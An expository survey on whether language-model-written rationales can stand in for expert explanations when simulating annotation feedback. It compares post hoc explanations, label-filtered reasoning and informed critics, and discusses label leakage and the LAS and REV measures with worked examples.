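# Model-generated reasoning as a substitute for expert rationales in simulated annotation feedback

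## Why annotation research simulates expert feedback

Text annotation means labelling pieces of text so that people can count them, search them or train software on them. For example, a psychologist might label diary entries by emotion. Annotators work from a codebook, also called annotation guidelines, which defines each label and sets rules for doubtful cases. Language models now do much of this labelling. Researchers build systems in which an expert checks the model's labels, corrects the wrong ones and explains the corrections, so that the model does better on the next batch. Testing such a system requires many expert explanations. Researchers often lack these, so they have a language model write them instead.

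### How a correction travels through the system

*iPOE* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2026) uses this item as an illustration: "I felt … when I had to do the dishes earlier." It comes from crowd-enVent, a dataset in which contributors briefly described events that had made them feel a particular emotion. The makers of the dataset then blanked out the emotion word, and the annotator must choose it from twelve emotions and a "no emotion" option. The gold label (the one that counts as correct) is boredom. It comes from the writer, who knew what they had felt, whereas in most projects experts set the gold labels or several annotators agree on them.

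In a system with a reviewer, a language model labels the items first. Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) call it the annotator model in *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis*. Suppose the model reads the codebook and the dishes item and answers "no emotion". The reviewer enters "boredom" and writes a sentence explaining why. That sentence is a rationale, and it is an expert rationale if the reviewer has the domain knowledge the task requires. System designs differ mainly in where they put the correction.

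Expert feedback can be used to revise a model's prompt. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a web application that turns an expert's codebook into prompts and has a model label a batch of texts. The expert reads the results and comments in free text. The application condenses the comments into general rules, stores them in a memory for that project and codebook version, and proposes a new prompt. The expert reviews the changes and approves or rejects them.

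Feedback can also go into the codebook, as it usually does in human annotation projects. Even specialists disagree about which phrases in a medical abstract count as disease mentions and where each mention starts and ends. So several annotators label the same documents, compare results, and rewrite the rules where they disagreed. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, reproduce this process with a language model as moderator. The annotator model labels ten documents, and a comparison with the gold labels identifies the most frequent kind of mismatch. A language model then explains the pattern, turns the explanation into an if–then rule with exceptions, and adds the rule to the guidelines. One rule required annotators to tag every condition in a list describing a patient (anemia, lymphadenopathy, rash), because the annotator model had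 been skipping them.

The third place feedback can go is a store of past cases. In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) paired a fixed model with a growing memory of errors that users had pointed out, along with the users' advice. When a new input resembled an old one, a second model applied the old advice to the new output. *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022) adds entries from a similar memory to a model's prompt, on the assumption that similar inputs bring similar errors. In *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe ARIA, a system they developed for the payment service TikTok Pay. ARIA adds dates to its stored rules and flags an old rule as possibly outdated when an expert's newer explanation contradicts it.

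Retraining is the remaining option: the corrections become training data and change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

### Why there are so few rationales

All of these designs depend on explanations, which annotation projects usually discard or never collect. Writing a rationale takes longer than clicking a label, and the time of people qualified to write one is expensive. For most of the history of machine learning, nobody needed rationales because classifiers trained on labels alone.

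The four datasets in Li and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how many human explanations are available. Crowd-enVent has explanations for 985 items, compared with 5,184 items in its training set. HealthFC, a health fact-checking dataset, has them for all of its training items, but there are only 600. HealthVer, which has 11,464 training items for a similar task, has no explanations. HateXplain has them for all 9,132 of its training items, but they are highlighted words with no written reason why those words matter.

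Filling such gaps by hand is slow and expensive. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write the rationales for its training items, aiming for 20,000 items in each of 18 datasets. Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, cite six minutes as the time a crowd worker took to write one correction of a faulty database query. At that rate, writing 20,000 rationales for one dataset would take 2,000 hours, and physicians cost more than crowd workers.

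Experts are also busy with the work the system is meant to reduce. Staff at TikTok Pay took about 12 minutes to handle one case. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that developing a robust codebook takes months.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations are worth collecting when labels are already available. When He and colleagues let ARIA ask experts only for labels, with a budget of 100 queries, it caught 79.5% of the true sanctions matches instead of 83.3%, a difference of six cases out of 156. The effect on non-matches is more convincing, because the full version cleared some 330 more of the 11,690 innocent customers. However, *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) reports only modest gains from adding expert rationales to pathology reports, and better results from spending the effort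 on more labelled reports. The value of explanations probably depends on the task and on how the system uses them. Finding out requires running many systems on many explanations, which the shortage of expert explanations prevents.

A researcher in this position can leave the feedback feature untested. Yuan and colleagues did something close to this. Their application lets experts write comments, but the gains they report (13.0 points of accuracy for one coder and 7.4 for another) come from an automatic optimiser using labels that the coders had already supplied. They ran no live user study. The alternative is to simulate the feedback by having a model or program write what the reviewer would have written. Most annotation datasets have gold labels that identify the wrong answers, but the simulated reviewer has to make up the reasons they are wrong.

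### From simulated users to simulated experts

Developers of dialogue systems used simulated users, such as a customer booking a cinema ticket, before current language models existed. Work on interactive semantic parsing extended this to simulating users' corrections. A semantic parser translates an ordinary question into a formal query that a database can run. In the interactive version, the parser shows the user an explanation of its query, the user writes a sentence about what is wrong with it, and a correction model repairs the query. Training the correction model takes thousands of these sentences, and sentences collected for one parser's mistakes may not suit another's.

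Yan and colleagues trained a language model, T5, to simulate user corrections. Given the user's question, the wrong query and the correct one, it produces the sentence a user might have written. They trained it on people's corrections of one parser's mistakes, then used it to write about 2,400 corrections for the mistakes of another parser, EditSQL. Adding these to the original training set of 6,829 examples raised the share of EditSQL's errors that the correction model fully repaired from 25.70% to 29.22%. In a second experiment, they kept only 5 to 20% of the human corrections and simulated the rest, and the correction model performed about as well as one trained on the full human set.

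Both experiments used the simulated sentences only for training and tested on feedback that people had written, so the reported gain was measured on real users' words. Later work has often stopped testing on human-written feedback.

Prompt-optimisation tools, which search for the prompt wording that gets the best labels out of a model, show the change. Li and Klinger (2024), in *iPrOp*, involve a person in the search. In each round, the user sees competing prompts, some example texts with the model's labels and explanations, and a performance score, then picks the prompt they prefer. To reduce the user's work, a simulated user can take over any of the human steps. In the published test, a simulated user picked the prompts, always choosing the one with the highest F1 score (a standard accuracy measure that balances missed items against false alarms) on a fixed sample of training data. Scores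 on three emotion datasets tended upwards over 15 rounds. This shows that the system runs, but it can hardly show what a person would add, because a rule that always picks the top score ignores the explanations and the readability of the prompt, which were the reasons for involving a person. Li and Klinger left the user study for later.

In testing ARIA, He and colleagues extended simulation to experts and their reasons. On TikTok Pay, compliance staff answered the system's questions. In a second experiment, on a public collection of commercial contracts, a language model replaced the staff. It played a senior legal counsel who was given the correct clause type and had to explain why it was correct. He and colleagues list this as a limitation because a simulated expert may lack a real one's depth of insight, biases and occasional errors.

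### Two explanations of the same label

The clearest example of such a substitute is the dishes item, for which Li and colleagues print a human explanation, a model's explanation, and the codebook rule that a language model drew from each.

| | From a person | From a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "I hate the repetitive nature of dishes. Ugh." | Doing the dishes is a "mundane and routine task", and the text shows no strong emotion or excitement, which points to a lack of engagement |
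| Rule drawn from it | Choose boredom if the writer reacts badly to a repetitive or tedious task and lets frustration or disdain show | Choose boredom if the task is mundane or routine and the text carries no strong emotion |

Li and colleagues judge that the two kinds of rule follow similar patterns, and the rules are similar in form. Some of this similarity comes from the rule-writing step. For example, the full version of the left-hand rule also mentions a lack of "engagement or enjoyment", which the model that wrote the rule added to the person's eight words.

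The person's rule treats boredom as an unpleasant feeling, while the model's rule applies it when a text about a chore expresses no feeling. The model's rule fits the visible text better, since the sentence about the dishes has no "hate" or "ugh" in it, only a mild "had to". But it gives the annotator model no way to tell boredom from "no emotion". This matters in this dataset because contributors asked for a boring event and contributors asked for an event that left them unmoved often wrote about the same things, such as lectures, queues, shopping and cooking. The person's rule has the opposite weakness. For an invented item such as "I felt … when my flatmate left me the dishes for the third night running", it leans towards boredom where most readers would say anger.

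### What "can stand in for" may mean

So can the model's explanation stand in for the person's? That depends on which of three claims one has in mind.

*Content agreement* means that the model gives the same reasons as an expert for the same item. *Equal effect* means that a method improves by the same amount with model rationales as with expert ones. *Equal ranking* means that competing methods rank in the same order with either kind of rationale. People easily confuse the three, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

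On the dishes item, content agreement fails or at best holds only partly, but equal effect could still hold. If the test items about chores and queues all have the gold label boredom, both rules lead the annotator model to the right answer and accuracy rises by the same amount. Adding a few dozen "no emotion" items about chores to the test set would probably end that equality, even though neither explanation had changed.

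In Yan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, accurate feedback did not always help train the correction model. Besides the T5 simulator, they tried fixed templates such as "find this column in place of that one", which a program filled in by comparing the wrong query with the correct one. They found the templates cleaner than the human corrections, some of which were inaccurate or incomplete. Yet adding templates to the full training set left the correction rate on EditSQL's errors at 25.70%, while adding T5's looser paraphrases of the same information raised it to 29.22%. With very little human data, templates did help, though less than the simulator. Yan and colleagues suspect that templates describe errors in a way real users do not, and so teach the correction model the wrong language.

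Model rationales can also preserve the ranking of methods without equal effect, or have equal effect for one method and still change the ranking. Suppose a team compares a method that stores past cases with one that rewrites the codebook, and with expert rationales the first gains 8 points of accuracy and the second 5. If the gains with model rationales are 4 and 2, equal effect fails for both methods, but the team would still pick the right one. If the gains are 8 and 10, equal effect holds for the case-storing method, but the ranking flips. This could plausibly happen because the model's explanation of the dishes item is already close to a codebook rule, whereas "Ugh" is not. A method that turns explanations into rules may therefore benefit from model-written text when a method that stores whole cases does not.

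If model-generated rationales had the same effect as expert rationales on every method in a comparison, starting from the same baselines, the methods would rank the same with either. In practice, researchers can only show that the effects are equal within some margin, and two methods half a point apart can swap ranks within that margin.

Which claim matters depends on the use. A researcher choosing between two designs needs only equal ranking. A company that wants to know how much its reviewers' time will improve accuracy needs equal effect for the one method it plans to deploy. If the product is the codebook itself, to be published and given to human annotators, the reasons have to be right, and an accuracy score cannot show whether they are.

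## How the substitute rationale is produced

A researcher simulating an expert's feedback already has the item and its gold label. The main remaining choice is when to show that label to the model that writes the rationale. Three methods are common, illustrated here with the dishes item.

| Recipe | What the model sees | What the prompt asks for | What the researcher keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post hoc explanation | The item, the codebook and the label "boredom" | An explanation of why the label is boredom | The explanation |
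| Filtered reasoning | The item and the codebook | Step-by-step reasoning that ends in a label | Only reasoning that ends in "boredom" |
| Informed critic | The item, the label "boredom" and the annotator model's answer, "no emotion" | A comment on the mistake that does not give the answer away | The comment |

### Explaining a label the model already has

A post hoc explanation is a rationale that a model writes for a label it has already received. This method takes the least compute because each item needs only one request and every item gets a rationale. The simulated legal counsel in the ARIA experiment on contracts worked this way.

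He, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked in *AnnoLLM* whether GPT-3.5 could replace crowd workers. One task was to judge whether a keyword is relevant to a search query. For the query "google data studio sharepoint" and the keyword "sharepoint migration tool file share", the correct label was "Bad". They gave ChatGPT the task description, the pair and the label, and asked it to explain briefly why the relevance was bad. They then put four examples with such explanations into the prompt of a second model, which labelled new pairs.

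With the explanations, the second model got 75.6% of 1,000 test pairs right, compared with 67.8% with eight examples and no explanations, and 70.0% with no examples. Crowd workers got 71.5%. The explanations helped less on two other tasks. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.2% on deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and from 89.1% to 89.2% on yes/no questions about a passage.

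In a side experiment with models that are now long out of date, He et al. also asked ChatGPT for explanations without telling it the label, and accuracy on the keyword task fell to 72.8%. They think ChatGPT was sometimes explaining a wrong answer. They also noticed that its explanations opened by stating the label. Deleting that sentence from the explanations written with the label known lowered accuracy by less than a point, to 74.8%. The rest of an explanation can still reveal the label without stating it, so this result does not show how much the reasons themselves contributed.

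The recipe's weakness is that the model argues for whatever label it receives. If a clerical error had changed the dishes item's label to "anger", the same prompt would ask the model to explain anger, and the model would probably cite the words "had to". A human expert might object that the label looks wrong, but the prompt doesn't invite the model to object. The explanation also starts from the answer, so it may omit what made the item hard, such as how close boredom is to "no emotion".

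### Reasoning first and checking the label afterwards

Alternatively, the researcher can hide the label and have the model write out its reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The researcher then compares the answer with the gold label and discards the reasoning if they differ. When the model makes several attempts per item, this procedure is called rejection sampling.

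Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed this filter in *STaR* to train a model on its own reasoning. They had about ten worked examples and thousands of questions with known answers but no explanations. GPT-J, a fairly small model even then, wrote reasoning and an answer for every question. The researchers kept the texts that reached the right answer, fine-tuned (further trained) the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy reached 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained on the answers alone.

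The method assumes that reasoning that reaches the right answer is better than reasoning that does not. This assumption is less safe when bad reasoning can easily reach the right answer. In long addition, a wrong step nearly always produces a wrong sum, so a correct sum is strong evidence that the steps are correct. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a blind guess is right 20% of the time. Some of the rationales that passed the filter were circular. They consisted only of the claims that the answer must have the property in the question and that the chosen option has it.

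Readers may not notice such flaws. Crowd workers who ranked rationales for the same questions were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's to ones that people had written. Zelikman and colleagues think this shows how hard it is to get good rationales from people, not that the model reasons at a human level.

A little probability makes clear what the filter selects. Write x for the item, y for the gold label and r for the reasoning. The model produces r with probability p(r | x) and then gives the gold label with probability p(y | x, r). The texts that pass the filter therefore follow the distribution

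p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the model's overall chance of giving the gold label. Every term on the right describes the model. The expert's label decides which of the model's texts survive, but the expert's reasons do not enter the formula.

The filter is still in use. *LIME-LLM* (2026) needed highlighted words and short explanations for SST-2 (film-review sentences, positive or negative) and CoLA (sentences, grammatical or not), which have no human rationales. It first refined its prompts on HateXplain by comparing the words the model highlighted with the words people had highlighted. It then kept only the items on which the model's label matched the gold label. The comparison with human highlights adds a check, but it tested the prompts on hate speech, not on film reviews or grammar. Since both new tasks have two labels, a random guess would pass the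 filter half the time. Zelikman and colleagues had warned that many poor rationales get through when there are only two options, and they knew of no good way to remove them.

### Reconstructing the reasoning behind human ratings

The fullest application to annotation is in *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). It uses eight rating tasks from five datasets, covering short stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers. People had rated every item, but the datasets don't include their reasons. Zhang and colleagues set out to infer the missing reasoning, which they call a thinking trace.

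They used two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which write a long chain of thought before answering and let users read all of it. The model received the dataset's original codebook and one item, and wrote a trace ending in a rating. It did this sixteen times per item, independently, at a temperature of 1.0 (the temperature setting controls how much the outputs vary). Call the human rating of item i yᵢ, and the trace and rating from attempt j t′ᵢⱼ and y′ᵢⱼ. The retained set is

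T′ᵢ = { t′ᵢⱼ : j ∈ {1, …, 16} and y′ᵢⱼ = yᵢ }

The first trace in the set becomes the item's rationale. If the set is empty, the item has none.

One trace printed in the paper assesses how engaging a story is. In the story, a man feeds his family and then finds himself in a game with a genie over the ocean. The trace describes the transitions as jarring, adds that the mix of everyday and surreal events might intrigue some readers, and ends with a score of 2 out of 5. It reads like something a careful rater might write, but it is unknown whether the people who rated this story thought anything similar.

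Zhang and colleagues used the traces in two ways. The first was to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model, separately for each task, to write the trace and then the rating. They measured success mainly with Kendall's tau, which compares how often the model and the human raters put pairs of items in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement on the order, and 0 means no relation.

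Average tau rose from 0.197 to 0.281 with DeepSeek-R1's traces, and to 0.280 with those of gpt-oss-120b. The change varied widely across criteria. Tau on story complexity rose from 0.177 to 0.463, but on story engagement it fell from 0.275 to 0.048, so the fine-tuned model's ranking of stories by engagement was almost unrelated to the human one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the engagement data contained too few good examples. When they repeated the training on a Llama-based model of similar size, tau on engagement fell only from 0.305 to 0.292, so part of the larger drop was probably specific to the first model.

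Zhang and colleagues tested whether the traces caused the average gain by fine-tuning the same model on the ratings alone. Average tau was 0.191, slightly below the untrained model, and they conclude that the traces are essential. But the two training sets do not match. By their description, the labels-only model learned from all available ratings across all tasks, while each trace-trained model learned from one task and only from items with a matching trace. The labels-only model also had to answer without reasoning first, although its base model was built to reason. A closer control would train on the same items, task by task, with unfiltered traces. That would show whether the human labels improve the reasoning or whether any reasoning in the right format would be enough.

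The second use was to rewrite the codebook for models that users cannot fine-tune. A language model summarised ten traces for each rating level into step-by-step instructions. It also extracted short criticisms, such as "The lack of a coherent plot", from fifty traces per level. A program grouped similar criticisms and picked the most typical ones, which the language model used to write a new description of each rating level. In the original codebook, a story that scores 2 for complexity is "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new version adds that the story's elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected.

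Four commercial models then rated the test items with the old and new codebooks. Average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with the codebooks based on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and to 0.341 with those based on gpt-oss-120b's. The four models also agreed more with one another on average, though less on story engagement.

The complete codebook that Zhang and colleagues print for story complexity includes an instruction near the end to judge only engagement. This may be a mistake in assembling the appendix. If the models did use this text, their tau on complexity rose from 0.428 to 0.512 despite that instruction, which would be a good reason to read a generated codebook before giving it to people.

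#### Thinking traces against post hoc explanations

Many commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues also tried post hoc explanations on three tasks. They gave the model an item and its human rating, and the model wrote several explanations of how someone could reach that rating. They then removed every explicit mention of the rating and kept an explanation only if another model could still infer the right rating from it. This method takes more model calls than the ordinary filter. It also favours explanations that let a reader infer the label, whether or not they match the expert's reason.

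The table gives tau (higher is better) and mean squared error, the average squared difference between the models' ratings and the human ones (lower is better).

| Task | Original codebook | Codebook from thinking traces | Codebook from post hoc explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story engagement | tau 0.303, error 2.044 | tau 0.380, error 1.525 | tau 0.330, error 1.743 |
| Chatbot correctness | tau 0.354, error 1.920 | tau 0.370, error 1.724 | tau 0.376, error 2.275 |
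| Summary consistency | tau 0.166, error 2.861 | tau 0.188, error 2.591 | tau 0.172, error 2.533 |

The thinking traces did clearly better on story engagement, and the difference on summaries was small. On the chatbot task, the post hoc codebook gave the best tau of the three, but the error rose from 1.920 to 2.275, which is worse than with the original codebook. This can happen because tau measures only order. A model that marks every answer two points too low has a perfect tau and a squared error of 4. The post hoc codebook would therefore suit a project that needs to know which of two answers is better, but it would be worse than the original for one that publishes the ratings. Zhang and colleagues call the post hoc pipeline highly effective, but discuss only the story and summary results.

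They also leave open whether the traces are valid, calling the question beyond the scope of their work. In their conclusion, they nonetheless describe the traces as "high-fidelity proxies for the reasoning paths of human judges". Their experiments support the narrower claim that the traces are useful as training data and as raw material for codebooks. They did not test content agreement, because the datasets contain no human reasons to compare with. They also did not test equal effect, which would require a run with human-written traces.

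### What a match with the gold label proves

Imagine a rater who never reads the story and picks one of five ratings at random. Each attempt misses the gold rating with probability 0.8, so all sixteen attempts miss with probability 0.8^16, or about 0.028. The chance of at least one match is

1 − 0.8^16 ≈ 0.97

So this rater would supply a "reconstructed" rationale for about 97% of the items. The figure is nearly 100% with two labels and still 72% with the dishes item's thirteen options.

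Real models may guess almost at random on hard items, though not on every item. Suppose a model understands 50 of a dataset's 100 items and always rates those correctly, but guesses on the other 50. With one attempt per item, the filter keeps 50 sound texts and about 10 lucky ones. With sixteen attempts, it keeps the same 50 sound texts and about 49 lucky ones, so coverage rises from 60 items to 99 and the share of lucky texts rises from 17% to 49%. Zhang and colleagues chose sixteen attempts to balance coverage against the amount of computation. The example suggests that extra attempts have another drawback, because they add the items on which a match is the weakest evidence of sound reasoning.

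Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem when they drew more samples at higher temperatures to get more training data. More of the right answers came from wrong reasoning, the working in the arithmetic task degenerated into nonsense, and the resulting models were consistently worse. Their temperatures were 0.5 and 0.7, lower than the 1.0 that Zhang and colleagues used. DeepSeek-R1 is a far better reasoner than GPT-J, so presumably a much smaller share of its matches are lucky, but the published results don't include an estimate.

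A text that passes the filter therefore shows that the model found some line of reasoning from the item to the gold label within sixteen attempts. The filter removes reasoning that leads to the wrong label, and if the model matches the gold label most of the time, that suggests it can apply the codebook to this item. However, a match is weak evidence that an expert would give the same reasons, as the two explanations of the dishes item show. It also does not establish faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the model's answer.

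Keeping the first match also discards the number of matches, so an item with fourteen matches out of sixteen looks the same afterwards as an item with one. A researcher could require at least eight matches, which the random rater would achieve on only 0.7% of items. However, this would remove more of the difficult items.

### Which items the filter drops

If the model gives the gold label with probability p on each of 16 attempts, an item is kept with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16, which is 56% at p = 5% and 15% at p = 1%. If the model outputs "no emotion" for the dishes item every time, that item is dropped, along with most others like it.

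The expert and the model differ most on these items, so an expert's explanations would have taught the model most here. A codebook built from the surviving traces mostly describes how the model already reasons when it agrees with the expert. It may still help by making that reasoning more consistent, but it is a poor test of whether a system can learn from an expert who sees something the model does not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail on tasks where model and human judgement differ widely.

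On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the filter left Zelikman and colleagues with only 25.0% of the training questions. When the model failed a question, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning in the usual style, and deleted the hint before training. They call this rationalization. On CommonsenseQA it raised the share of usable questions from 69.7% to 86.7% and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, but on GSM8K it made little difference. The hinted texts are post hoc explanations, concentrated on the hardest questions, and users of the finished collection cannot tell them from unaided reasoning unless the researcher marks them.

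Zhang and colleagues also filtered the data before giving it to any model. Where a dataset had ratings from several people, they dropped items whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.0. This left 6,934 of 19,950 items in the translation data, which they used for both training and testing. The filter is reasonable because an item without human agreement has no reliable gold label. But their gains then apply to items on which people roughly agreed, and annotation projects tend to call in an expert when people disagree.

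### A critic that knows the answer

A model given the gold label can comment on the items the filter drops. It can also respond to the annotator model's particular mistake, as a reviewer would. To be useful, though, its comments must be based on what went wrong and must not simply give the answer.

In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) needed wrong actions with explanations to train a critic for AI agents that operate phones and computers. They used rules to introduce errors into recordings of correct actions, for instance by inserting a typing action before the click that activates the text box. They then told GPT-4o the category and cause of each error and had it write the rationale. They discarded any example where GPT-4o's verdict on the action contradicted the label. This produced about 310,000 examples, roughly half of them correct actions.

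The procedure combines a post hoc explanation with a label filter, but passing the filter is weaker evidence of sound reasoning here because GPT-4o knew what was wrong before it gave its verdict. The constructed errors still made better training data than errors GPT-4o had identified itself. On a test with human labels, a critic trained on 50,000 constructed errors judged 60.0% of actions correctly, compared with 55.4% for one trained on 50,000 errors GPT-4o had identified and 58.3% for the untrained model. But the critic learns only about the four kinds of mistake its designers thought of. A correct verdict also did not guarantee that the critic's reasons supported it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, the reasons and verdict conflicted in about 9.5% of cases. Wu and colleagues had to add a separate reward for consistency to bring that below 1%.

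Wu and colleagues describe no instruction to keep the answer secret, and training their critic did not require one. Secrecy matters when the comment goes to a model that is supposed to learn from it or try again, as in the programming setup of *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025). The model that wrote the code saw only a one-sentence version of each problem. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, played the user and commented on each attempt for up to five rounds. Pan and colleagues showed it the full problem, gave it a correct solution to bring it closer to an expert's level, and told it not to leak that solution.

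How well the feedback model could avoid giving away the answer depended on the form of the feedback. The prompts for a sentence or a paragraph end with a reminder not to copy the code, but the prompt for line-by-line corrections asks for the faulty line and its replacement, which is part of the answer. On the APPS programming problems, the coding models passed 27.1% of tests on average with one-sentence feedback, 38.1% with paragraphs and 42.8% with line corrections. They passed 33.5% with the full problem statement, one attempt and no feedback. The paragraphs and line corrections therefore probably conveyed more than the details missing from the problem statement, though the extra attempts would have helped too.

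The simulated user made mistakes even though it could see the solution. On ClassEval, another of the three test sets, its line corrections were right about whether the code worked only 77% of the time.

The form of the feedback also affected which coding model looked better. On LiveCodeBench, Gemma-2-27B passed 67.0% of tests with one-sentence feedback and Llama-3.1-8B passed 53.8%. With line corrections, Llama passed 64.7% and Gemma 62.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemma's clear lead disappeared even though the simulated user, the problems and the hidden solutions were the same. This is a concern for anyone who hopes for equal ranking in an annotation experiment, because a line in a prompt usually determines the length and form of simulated feedback. Pan and colleagues write that their setup "should not be used as an approximation of actual human users".

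In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) varied how much a teacher model reveals when it corrects a student model. The student played a text game in which it had to find and use household objects. The teacher, GPT-4o, was given the location of every object and corrected the student's moves and reasons, and the student then trained on the corrections. If the phone was on desk 1, a good correction would explain that phones are often on desks, so it makes sense to search desks before drawers. Telling the student to go to desk 1 would solve that game but teach it nothing it could use in the next one.

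The teacher's prompt had five versions, ranging from almost no use of the hidden information to open use of it. The student won 65.7% of games before any corrections. After one round of training, it won 73.1% with the most discreet teacher, about 91% with the middle one, and 5.2% with the most open one. Training with the most open teacher lowered the win rate because the student learned to act as if it knew where things were.

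Choudhury and Sodhi also derive a lower bound on what the best student from N rounds of training can achieve:

student's performance ≥ teacher's performance − H · (ε + γ)

Both performances are averages per step. H measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake, and γ is the learning error that remains after N rounds. The important term is ε, the gap between what the teacher does with the hidden information and what the best possible student could do without it. Relying more on the hidden information improves the teacher's performance but also increases ε.

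The dishes item has a similar range of possible comments. "Look again at the feeling" uses almost none of what the critic knows. "The writer reported being bored" is true, but it relies on a fact the annotator model will never have for a new text. Between these two, the critic could point out that "had to" presents the chore as an imposition, which "no emotion" does not account for. The annotator model could look for the same clue in other texts.

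## What knowing the correct label adds to the text

A critic that points out the words "had to" has already been given the answer, boredom, and its comment makes that answer easier to guess. Post hoc explanations and reasoning filtered by the gold label also make the label easier to guess. This confounds tests of simulated feedback, because the annotator model may improve either because it uses the reasons or because the text reveals the answer. Label leakage is the extent to which a rationale helps only because it reveals the label.

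How much leakage matters depends on how the comment is used. If the annotator model retries the same item after reading the comment, leakage raises the score directly, and that part of the gain will not carry over to new items. If the comment goes into a codebook, a memory or a training set, the system usually has the gold label anyway, because the reviewer's correction includes it. In that case, the labels alone might have produced the same gain.

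Researchers can't solve this by deleting everything that reveals the label, because good reasons reveal it too. "The writer had to do a repetitive job and sounds fed up" doesn't mention boredom, but most readers could infer that label from it. Three measures are meant to estimate what a rationale adds beyond the label.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, use a second model, the simulator, as a stand-in for a reader. The simulator predicts the label three times: from the item alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator gets the label right from the explanation alone. The measure, LAS, computes the benefit of explanations separately for leaking and non-leaking ones and averages the two:

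Gₖ = (1/nₖ) · Σ [ c(xᵢ, eᵢ) − c(xᵢ) ]

LAS = ½ · (G₀ + G₁)

Here x is the item, e is the explanation, and c is 1 if the simulator's prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sum runs over the nₖ items in group k, where k is 1 for leaking explanations and 0 for the rest. An invented set of 100 items shows the effect.

| Explanations | Items | Right from the item alone | Right with the explanation | Gain |
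|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 80 | 40 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 10 | 9 | −5 points |
| All | 100 | 58 | 89 | 31 points |

The raw gain is 31 points, but LAS is (40 − 5)/2 = 17.5 points. The adjustment is partial because the leaking group still gets half the weight. If 99 of 100 explanations merely stated the label and gained 40 points, and the other one had no effect, LAS would be 20.

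Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and about 97% of the time on SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They do not regard leakage as a fault in an explanation. Human explanations had a LAS of 14.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 4.3 on SNLI. Explanations from a model that wrote one for each possible answer scored 10.3 and 6.7, roughly the human level given the margins of error. Explanations that a similar model wrote before seeing any answer scored only 3.8 and 0.6.

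They also asked crowd workers to rate explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the label, while LAS hardly correlated with the ratings. So a researcher who validates simulated rationales by asking people whether they look good will tend to favor rationales that reveal the label.

### REV and its blind spot

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measure how much a rationale adds to a sentence that merely restates the question and the answer. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, that empty sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluation model, g′, predicts the label from the empty sentence b. Another, g, predicts it from b together with the rationale r. The score for label y is

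REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.4. If the rationale raises this to 0.8, REV is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A rationale that leaves it at 0.4 scores 0, and one that lowers it to 0.2 scores −0.69.

The table shows average scores on four datasets. ECQA and CoS-E are collections of explanations for CommonsenseQA, QuaRTz contains questions about how one quantity affects another, and e-SNLI adds explanations to SNLI. The model was T5, trained on the crowd workers' rationales.

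| Dataset | Crowd workers | Model given the gold label | Model reasoning before it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

When given the gold label, the model nearly matched the crowd workers on ECQA and QuaRTz and beat them on CoS-E, whose human explanations are known to be poor. Its scores fell on every dataset without the label. Chen and colleagues attribute the very low e-SNLI scores to rationales that follow a template such as "A implies B".

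A second cause is probably that SNLI has three fixed labels, and an empty sentence containing "implies" or "contradicts" already reveals the label. Most annotation tasks also have fixed labels. For the dishes item, the empty sentence might be "The writer felt bored when they had to do the dishes." If g′ gives boredom a probability of 0.97 from that sentence alone, even a perfect rationale can score no more than 0.03.

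*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale lists facts: Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. Rationales of this kind averaged −0.038 on REV, while bare statements of the answer ("The answer is True") averaged 0.147. LAS was undefined for the bare answers because all of them leaked the label.

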